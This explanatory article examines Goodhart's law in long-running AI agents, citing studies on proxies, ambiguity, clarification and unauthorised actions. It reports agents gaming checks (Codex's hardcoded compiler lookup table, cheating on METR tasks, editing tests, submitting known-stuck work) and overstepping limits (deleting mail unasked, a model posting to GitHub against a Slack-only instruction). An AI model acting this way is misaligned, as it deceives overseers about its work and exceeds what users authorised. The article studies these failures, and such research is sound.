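# Goodhart's law in AI agents: how long chains of tool calls drift from what the user meant

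## Proxies, agents and the ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it wherever a number stands in for something harder to observe, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. It matters for AI agents because an agent can seldom observe whether its user got what they wanted. The agent works towards things it can observe instead, and on a long task it may take thousands of actions before anyone looks at the result.

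A user with 4,000 messages types "tidy my inbox" to an agent with access to the account. The user means: get rid of the newsletters, keep anything to do with money or family, put the project mail where I can find it, write to nobody, and delete nothing for good without asking me. The user would never think of saying most of this, and may not have decided some of it, such as whether the school newsletter counts as family. The agent can see how many messages are left in the inbox, who sent them, how old they are, which ones are unread, and whether the mail server accepted its last command, but none of these is the same as tidiness.

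*Intent* is what the user wants, including the limits they would state if asked. A *proxy* is something measurable that the agent pursues in place of the intent, such as a low message count. A *check* is a test, score or stopping condition that determines whether a piece of work counts as done, such as "fewer than 50 messages left".

An *agent* is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it stops. Each action the model takes beyond writing text, such as searching the mailbox or moving a message, is a *tool call*. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs the tool calls, manages the model's memory and sets its permissions. A harness could let the agent move messages but not delete them. One attempt at the task, from the instruction to the last action, is a *run*, and its full record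 is the *trajectory*. During a run the agent usually sets itself *subgoals*, smaller tasks such as "deal with the newsletters first".

*Horizon* means the length of a task, which people measure in steps, amount of work, or the time a skilled person would need. A task can be long by one measure and short by another. Sorting 4,000 messages takes many steps, but each is easy and a dozen people could share them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, would not call that a long task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

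### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, a central bank might find that growth in some measure of money has gone along with spending for years, and try to control spending through that measure. Banks and borrowers then adjust, and the relationship no longer holds. Most people today quote a looser version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

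That looseness covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. The paper imagines a "regulator" who cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. In a Goodhart effect, the statistical relationship between G and M collapses when the regulator optimises for M. The paper's examples concern wind speeds and school tests, but each variant has a counterpart in an agent's work.

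The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Suppose the agent writes twenty rules for spotting newsletters, tries each on the same hundred messages and keeps the rule with the best score. The winner is probably a good rule, but it probably also happened to suit those hundred messages, so it will do somewhat worse on the other 3,900. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, and a high M usually reflects both a high G and lucky noise. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this variant as the most fundamental, and as unavoidable, because it requires only an inexact metric. It is also fairly mild, because picking by score still beats picking at random.

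The *extremal* variant occurs when the search reaches a region where the old relationship fails. An agent might notice that the older a message is, the less likely the user is to reopen it, which is true of the last two years of mail. So the agent starts deleting the oldest messages first. But the few left from 2009 are there because the user chose to keep them, such as a scan of a birth certificate and letters from a parent who has since died. In this case, the relationship between age and reopening really is different for the oldest mail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a plainer cause, a rule that was always too simple and looked adequate only because nobody had tried it outside a narrow range.

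In the *causal* variant, someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. Unread messages often mean unfinished business, so a falling unread count is normally a good sign. But an agent can bring the count to zero by marking everything as read, which finishes none of that business. A programming agent does the same thing when it edits a failing test instead of fixing the faulty program. An agent can make the count worthless even if it understands exactly how unread flags work.

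The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. Companies that send marketing mail want it to stay in the inbox. If they learn that agents keep any message with "invoice" in the subject line, they will add the word to their own subject lines, and it will no longer distinguish invoices from marketing. A related form, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, an agent told to close as many support tickets as possible could open trivial ones and close them.

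How some of these cases are classified depends on who counts as the regulator. If the agent chose the unread count as its own yardstick and then zeroed it, it defeated its own measure, and the case is causal. If the user set the yardstick and the agent zeroed it to pass, the case is a cobra effect. Manheim and Garrabrant make this distinction for a teacher who alters grades. It matters because a better choice of subgoals may fix the causal case, while the cobra case needs a check that the agent cannot reach.

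*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means scoring well on a check in a way that defeats its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to compression. A check maps many different pieces of work onto one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same mark, and a system under pressure to score well drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone pushes a proxy, for example by making many attempts and keeping the best-scoring one. All four variants of Goodhart's law depend on it to some degree, though the mathematics of how the gap between proxy and goal grows differs between them.

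### Wrong target, missed target, exceeded authority

Bad results can have causes other than Goodhart's law. Suppose an electricity bill has vanished from the user's inbox. The agent may have pursued the wrong target by trying to empty the inbox. It may have had the right target, keeping bills, but mistaken this one, a blurry scan in Portuguese, for an advertisement. Or the user may have asked only for suggestions, in which case the agent exceeded its authority by moving anything.

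*Overreach*, action beyond what the user authorised, does not depend on how things turn out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, illustrate this with an inbox too. A user asks which messages she could archive or delete, and the agent, while drawing up its list, deletes a handful itself. They were all promotions, and she has lost nothing she needed. She had still not given it permission. (The story is invented, though an agent did delete mail from a real inbox in February 2026.)

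To measure overreach separately from success, Zhang and colleagues wrote an "authorization contract" for each of 286 tasks, containing the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the assignment. They judged each trajectory against the criteria and, separately, against the list. For example, an agent that has to find the cause of a programming error, and may consult a forum, can report the correct fix but still exceed its authority by posting the user's private code there. Across 6,864 trajectories, from four models in three harnesses, 19.2% contained an unauthorised action. On matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% where the action would do direct harm and 20.8% where it would not, so a safety test that looks only for damage would miss many unauthorised actions. The researchers built the tasks from 44 real cases of overreach, added pressures to overstep,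 and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of everyday behaviour.

An agent also does not gain permission for an action by preparing for it. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents that hand work to one another, treats this as a rule. An agent that has gathered 600 newsletters into a folder called "to delete" has no more right to delete them than it had at the start. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach more narrowly, as how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond the scope the user intended. What an agent knew is harder to establish than what it did, and the two definitions will give different counts for the same runs.

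It is harder to tell whether an agent pursued the wrong target or missed the right one. Much of the evidence about long runs can't settle this, because a record of the final state, with the bill gone, fits both explanations. One could run the task again with an explicit instruction to keep bills, though few studies do. If the bill survives, the agent was able to recognise it, and the problem was what it was aiming for in the first run.

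Cheating makes it even harder to tell whether an agent was unable to do a task or pursued the wrong goal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt, in June 2026, to find the length of software task that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours of human work if those runs counted as failures, about 71 if they were left out, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. When an agent cheats, we learn that it tried to pass the check, but not whether it could have done the work honestly. The two failures may well be connected, because an agent that can't do a task has more reason to cheat. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them.

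### What is wrong with a proxy?

A message count is not the same thing as a tidy inbox. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in 2026, Neth argues that this difference alone is not enough to call the proxy defective. Proxies distort what people value by definition, since they leave things out, but they also let people act when what they value is too complicated to measure. It is therefore unclear whether proxies are bad overall, so Neth asks under what conditions maximising one leads to bad outcomes.

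In a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the world has several features, each with a lowest possible value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives every feature it omits to its lowest value, because any resources still spent on those features could go towards the proxy instead.

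This does not yet show harm, because whether maximising a proxy leaves someone worse off can depend on where they started. In Neth's example there are two goods, x and y. True value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, resources impose the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each good, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who began with 2 of each, a total of 4. Both end up below the best available total of about 6.64, which requires equal amounts of the two goods.

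Neth therefore distinguishes loss relative to the best achievable state from loss relative to the starting state. Maximising a proxy is certain to end worse than doing nothing if the proxy omits some feature that starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Neth calls this condition Actual Balance and finds it plausible for many things people care about. The result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

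Anyone who claims that an agent's proxy failed has to name something the user cares about that the proxy leaves out, and show that pursuing the proxy, rather than some unrelated event, made it worse than a stated baseline. An agent that files 3,900 messages by a crude rule and misplaces two may leave the user much better off than before, though not as well off as a careful human assistant would have. The crudeness of the rule is therefore not enough to prove failure. But no reduction in the message count makes up for losing the only copy of a contract. Neth's conclusion also allows that a proxy may serve well if nobody optimises it too hard. For example, an agent that stops at 50 messages does less damage than one that goes on to zero.

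### How long agents now work alone

The most widely cited figures on task length come from METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human expert if an agent is expected to succeed at it half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can act unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

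At the start of 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few tasks of that length. By November, after METR had added longer tasks, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

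METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can score, and agents do best on such work. METR reports that agents complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse when the work needs strategic judgment.

Success on ordinary delegated work is lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention. The figures in March were 23% and 13%, though the tasks researchers delegated also changed between the two months. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and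 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one. The benchmark horizon is an extrapolation, which makes the size of the gap doubtful but not its direction.

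Running time is another separate quantity. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, so the figure must add together agents running in parallel. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

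## How a vague instruction becomes a definite target

The instruction "tidy my inbox" is too vague to carry out. Before an agent moves a message, it needs to know what counts as a newsletter or an old message, and whether tidying includes deleting. If the user hasn't decided these things, the agent will, often without saying so, and it then works towards its own version of the request.

### From request to reading

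An agent starts with the possible meanings of a request. "Tidy" might mean archiving everything in an inbox older than a month, sorting all 4,000 messages into folders, or deleting the promotions. The agent fills in missing details from context, such as the user's existing folders, and from what people usually wanted in its training data. Then it chooses one interpretation and acts on it. It may do all this in a sentence of reasoning, or leave no record of it.

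Suppose the agent finds a half-used folder called "Archive" and chooses the first reading. It now has a definite target, an inbox with no messages older than thirty days. The agent can count such messages, so it has a proxy and a check, but it chose the thirty-day cutoff itself.

Models fill some gaps in their instructions by habit much better than others. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of work, including travel advice, and left some of them out of the instructions. The models tested, which are now old, reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Many limits on what an agent may do to an inbox are also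 conditional, for example "delete promotions, unless there's a ticket in one". Model updates also changed how the gaps were filled. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim when the instructions didn't ask for it.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced this gap-filling in research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They removed details from the questions in three benchmarks and compared the agents' searches. When the scope was removed from a question, fewer of the words in the search queries came from the user. More of them appeared nowhere in the question, the earlier queries or the retrieved documents, so they probably came from the model's training. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote about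 people coughing up blood instead, and its report's score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The citations in these reports supported the claims about as often as before, so checking every source would not have revealed that a report answered the wrong question. The same problem affects an agent that checks its own work. If it misreads the request and bases its tests on that misreading, the tests will pass even though the work doesn't do what the user asked.

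Models can often recognise an ambiguous request when asked to look for ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than that figure suggests. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered, and no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

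*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a joint task also rarely asked about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on a guess, even though this could waste effort. But in a conversation the other person can object a moment later, while an agent may work for hours before anyone sees what it assumed.

### How silent choices multiply

If an agent makes ten choices without asking the user, and each has a 90% chance of matching what the user wanted, the chance that all ten match is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 95% per choice it is about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Getting nine choices out of ten right is good by most standards, but the one wrong choice may be to delete something permanently.

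This calculation assumes the choices are independent. But an agent that understands one of a user's preferences may well understand others, so mistakes cluster in some runs and the chance of a perfect run is higher than 35%.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On a tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete task at least once in three attempts. It solved 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two, close to the 37% expected if each missing detail reduced success independently. The four other models did better with two details missing than this calculation would predict. GPT-5.2, for example, fell only from 44.7% to 40.3%. The comparison between one and two missing details is rough because the two groups contained different tasks. The percentages also overstate the harm from an ordinary omission, because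 Pu and colleagues deliberately included many omissions that had made agents fail in trials. They found that a vague phrase could be worse than leaving the detail out, because agents given "the file" often assumed they knew which file was meant, while an omission was easier to notice.

Writing everything down in advance only partly helps, because models follow long lists imperfectly and users may not know what to write. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall by as much as 19% as they added requirements. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rewritten a question after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of them, the final version contained information that the first had lacked. The researchers often found out what they had failed to specify by seeing the wrong answer.

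### Guessing at permission

Some gaps concern what the agent is allowed to do. AuthorizationBench, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs, covers 14 kinds of pressure that might lead an agent into one. Five of them come from the user's own instructions or settings:

- a limit that is vague about what it covers
- a phrase with two plausible readings
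- an old instruction that no longer applies but looks as if it does
- goals that conflict, with no indication of which comes first
- a standing setting that contradicts the current request

Seven more are ordinary features of the environment, such as a tempting item next to the ones in the task, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. The last two are malicious: planted text that orders an unauthorised action, and forged documents that make such an action look approved.

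In 87 matched pairs of tasks that differed only in the type of pressure, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). This may be because developers train models to distrust planted commands, while a vague limit doesn't look suspicious.

Completing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. Of the 6,327 runs that completed their task, 19.1% contained an unauthorised action, almost the same as the rate across all runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting, and did not correlate with how often each combination completed its tasks.

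More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.3% when Zhang and colleagues set the models to reason briefly and 19.1% when they set them to reason at length. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Reasoning for longer may help an agent notice a limit, but it can't give the agent a fact that only the user knows.

Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases. The lower figure matters more to someone who delegates the same job every week.

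The benchmark caps tasks at five minutes and 35 turns, so it can't show what happens over hours or days. Its simulated user has a fixed intent, while real users change their minds and don't always reply. For each task, the judge looked only for actions on a fixed list, so it would have missed any unauthorised action not on the list. It can also be unclear which actions are unauthorised. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer counted this as overreach, but the automated judge treated it as helpful context.

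### When two instructions conflict

An agent can also have conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a long-running model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model submitted its result on GitHub, despite restrictions that should have prevented this.

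The instruction to use only Slack rules out entering the contest on GitHub. The person who assigns a task can limit it, and a document the agent finds along the way can't remove that limit. The contest's rules explain how to enter, but they don't give the agent permission to do so. The block on outside access also indicated that the agent shouldn't enter. A system that tries to satisfy every instruction it finds might miss this and decide that Slack is for reporting to colleagues and GitHub is for entering the contest. That reading ignores the word "only" and gives the document as much authority as the person who assigned the task.

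Posting only to Slack would also have been an easier mistake to fix, because someone could have submitted a public entry the next day if the user had wanted one. Publication was much harder to reverse. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on the idea.

It is unclear whether the model weighed the two instructions and chose badly, or lost track of the first one during a long run. The model's persistence also contributed. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they couldn't complete it. They seem to have misread the task in the same way, but the misreading did no damage.

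### When to ask

An agent that is unsure what the user meant can guess or ask. Asking is worthwhile if w × L > c, where w is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of interrupting the user.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has misjudged which promotions the user wants gone, and asking would take two minutes of the user's time. If the agent plans to archive the promotions, a mistake might take five minutes of searching to fix. The expected loss is half a minute, so it should go ahead. If it plans to delete them permanently, and one contains a ticket that would take five hours to replace, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so it should ask. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" works badly because the agent is equally uncertain in both cases.

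*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version of the rule. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would turn out on average if it had the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If no question leaves a positive number, it stops asking and acts. The simple rule is the special case in which the answer removes all doubt. If an answer removes only a fraction f of the risk, the test becomes f × w × L > c, and fewer questions are worth asking.

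The agent may also be able to make a mistake easier to undo, for example by archiving instead of deleting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this in the agent's decision whether to ask or act, so the agent is more likely to act when the user can easily correct it afterwards. In the paper's tests, this method got better results with fewer questions than the alternatives, which included prompting and choosing the question that would reduce uncertainty most.

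The agent can also look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, who trace the idea of weighing action against interruption to work by Horvitz in 1999, model this as a search that may fail. Let r be the chance that the answer is somewhere in the records, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

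r × s × (1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − r + r × (1 − s)ᵏ).

With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so at some point the agent should stop looking and ask. An agent with other work may be better off asking sooner, because it can carry on with that work while it waits.

All of these rules depend on w, which the agent has to estimate. If an agent puts the chance of a misreading near zero, it will never ask, however good the rule. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that coding agents struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. In the study by Wen and colleagues, most reports on questions with missing details showed no sign that the agent had noticed. Even when questions were stripped of every important detail, two of the three agents asked for clarification at most 2% of the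 time, and the third, GPT-5.4, asked 13–18% of the time.

An agent could instead state its assumption and continue, which lets the user see the choice. But in three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that ignored the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may do so mainly when the gap is large.

### What agents gain by asking

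In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a client's answers help an agent do software work. They adapted 100 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software without further help. It succeeded only if the software passed every hidden test.

| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
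|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The jobs were the same in each condition, so this is good evidence that the information made the difference. Asking closed 62% of the gap for one model and 52% for the other. Stronger models did better, and GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the jobs after asking. Part of the remaining gap came from questions the agents never asked, but they also misunderstood some of the replies. Depending on the model, they later answered incorrectly on 3–6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

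Li and colleagues had told the agents to clarify critical details, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would ask unprompted. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), left agents to decide when to ask. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks contained several gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. Models from early 2026 passed 75–89% of the tasks when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

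Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It asked better questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database work also improved at software tasks, so it had probably learned something more general than which database details tend to be missing.

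The timing of an answer matters too, because it can't help with work the agent has already done and can't undo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a piece of information and then supplied it at a fixed point in the run. When agents on a tool-use benchmark lacked the goal, they solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts if they received it 10% of the way through the run. This fell to 50% at 30% of the run and 39% at 70%, which was no better than never receiving it. When they lacked the data source, success fell more slowly, but agents that received it at 90% did worse than those that never did. Some of these figures rest on very few tasks, and late answers can still help in some cases, as a missing constraint did in code repair even at 90%.

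In 300 further sessions where agents could choose when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the instruction left out the goal, questions at these points came too late.

But an agent can't always ask at the start, because it can't see some gaps until it has looked around. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it identified 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to the database. So the best time to ask is often after the agent has inspected the material but before it has changed anything. In the inbox, it could read the folder names and count the senders before asking whether school newsletters count as family.

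Asking the user may also help agents stay within their authority. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning setting and type of work.

This association doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mostly in tasks where the limit was easy to see and they would have respected it anyway. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, which a distracted person might not do. In 68.4% of the runs that contained both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent first asked a question after the first such action, too late to prevent it. A stronger test would allow questions in a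 random selection of runs, forbid them in the rest, and compare the rates of overreach.

### The case against asking too often

Even if asking helps, an agent that asks about everything can take up too much of the user's time. Ten questions about an inbox, at two minutes each, take 20 minutes, and the user might have preferred to do the tidying. Pu and colleagues point out that questions also break the user's concentration, can hold up the work until a reply arrives, and erode trust when there are too many. A user who faces constant requests for approval may start to agree without reading them, and then the requests no longer protect anyone.

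Asking more questions does not bring a proportional benefit. On the tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both gained 32 percentage points, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Sonnet asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, where it kept about two thirds of the improvement in partial scores. Whether fewer interruptions justify the lost improvement depends on what the agent gets wrong without the extra answers.

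Unnecessary questions can also make the work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that the answers to additional questions added irrelevant or unusable material to the agent's context, which offset the information gained. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the share of gaps an agent resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant into one score. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5 out of 100.

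When several agents work for one person, a question that one agent could have answered from old records may also delay another that can't continue without a reply. Wang and colleagues show that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their simulations, a method that also accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. An agent that knows only its own task can estimate the harm a mistake would do, but not how much an interruption will affect everyone else.

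## How splitting a task into subgoals multiplies the proxies

Once an agent has decided what "tidy my inbox" means, it usually divides the work. It might set four subgoals: archive the newsletters, file the project mail, label anything to do with money, and clear out messages more than a month old. Each subgoal needs its own check, such as "no message from a mailing list is left in the inbox". The agent now has four proxies to satisfy instead of one, and it may split each subgoal again.

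Splitting a task often helps. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the same 61 software tasks. Everything worked at the end of 40.3% of runs when the model received all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when they arrived in stages. The staged runs also gave the models more turns, which may explain some of the gain. But a model that handles one requirement at a time can still produce parts that don't work together.

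### How every check can pass when the task has failed

Suppose the user's project team sends its weekly update through a mailing list. The agent archives the updates along with the newsletters, then files the project mail still in the inbox. The inbox now has no mailing-list messages and no unfiled project mail, so both checks pass, but the updates are missing from the project folder. Each subgoal was reasonable, and the error arose because the updates fell under both.

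Passing every check guarantees the goal only if each check establishes its subgoal and the subgoals together achieve the goal. Better checks can't make up for a missing subgoal. An agent that carefully confirms the newsletters are gone still hasn't checked whether it obeyed a limit that no subgoal mentions, such as "write to nobody".

The checks may also share an assumption. If the agent sorts all the senders into categories at the start and wrongly lists the user's bank as an advertiser, the mistake carries into every later subgoal, and any check that uses the same list will pass. Four passing checks are then much weaker evidence than they seem, because they could all be wrong for the same reason.

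The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A task with n parts has n separate checks but n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. The last column below shows the chance of at least one conflict if each pair independently has a 1% chance of conflicting.

| Parts | Separate checks | Pairs | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 36% |
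| 30 | 30 | 435 | 99% |

The table overstates the risk for well-organised work, because good design keeps many pairs of parts from interacting. But it leaves out failures that involve three or more parts.

Conflicts also arise when later work damages earlier work. Feng and colleagues kept testing requirements that a model had already met, and 11.4% of them failed a later check. When a model repaired one reported fault, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time. Agents seldom notice these problems. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend their own software over two to ten stages. After a stage failed, the agents missed the error in later stages about 95% of the time, and their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

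In large programs, an agent may never find all the parts it needs to change. *LoLBench* (2026) analysed the failures of 28 agents on large software systems. The most common cause was that the agent had changed some of the right files and modules but missed others.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success on the parts can diverge from success on the whole. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, an agent received a written specification and visible tests, most of which covered a single feature. It could run these tests and revise its program repeatedly. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the features.

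One task was to build a database. The visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows, and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification required such combinations and included a warning that people would use the software this way. A reference solution passed both sets of tests, so the task was possible.

Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. Agents of every kind passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43–48 points under all three methods the researchers used to organise its revisions.

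The gap was larger on larger tasks. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and specifies that this is the increase at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. But size is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

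Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing number of connections between parts, but their short and long tasks also differ in test density and programming language. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, but the long programs are about nine times the size, so they have one visible test per 844 lines, compared with one per 96 for the short tasks. Most of the short tasks use Python, while nearly all the long ones use C, which leaves more for the programmer to manage. A fairer test of the explanation would keep the language and test density constant and vary only how much the parts depend on one another.

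Giving the agents longer to revise their programs did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew. For Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the typical gap started fairly small and rose in later steps. The researchers had seen a clearer trend in an earlier study, where agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

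In the most blatant case in *SpecBench*, Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

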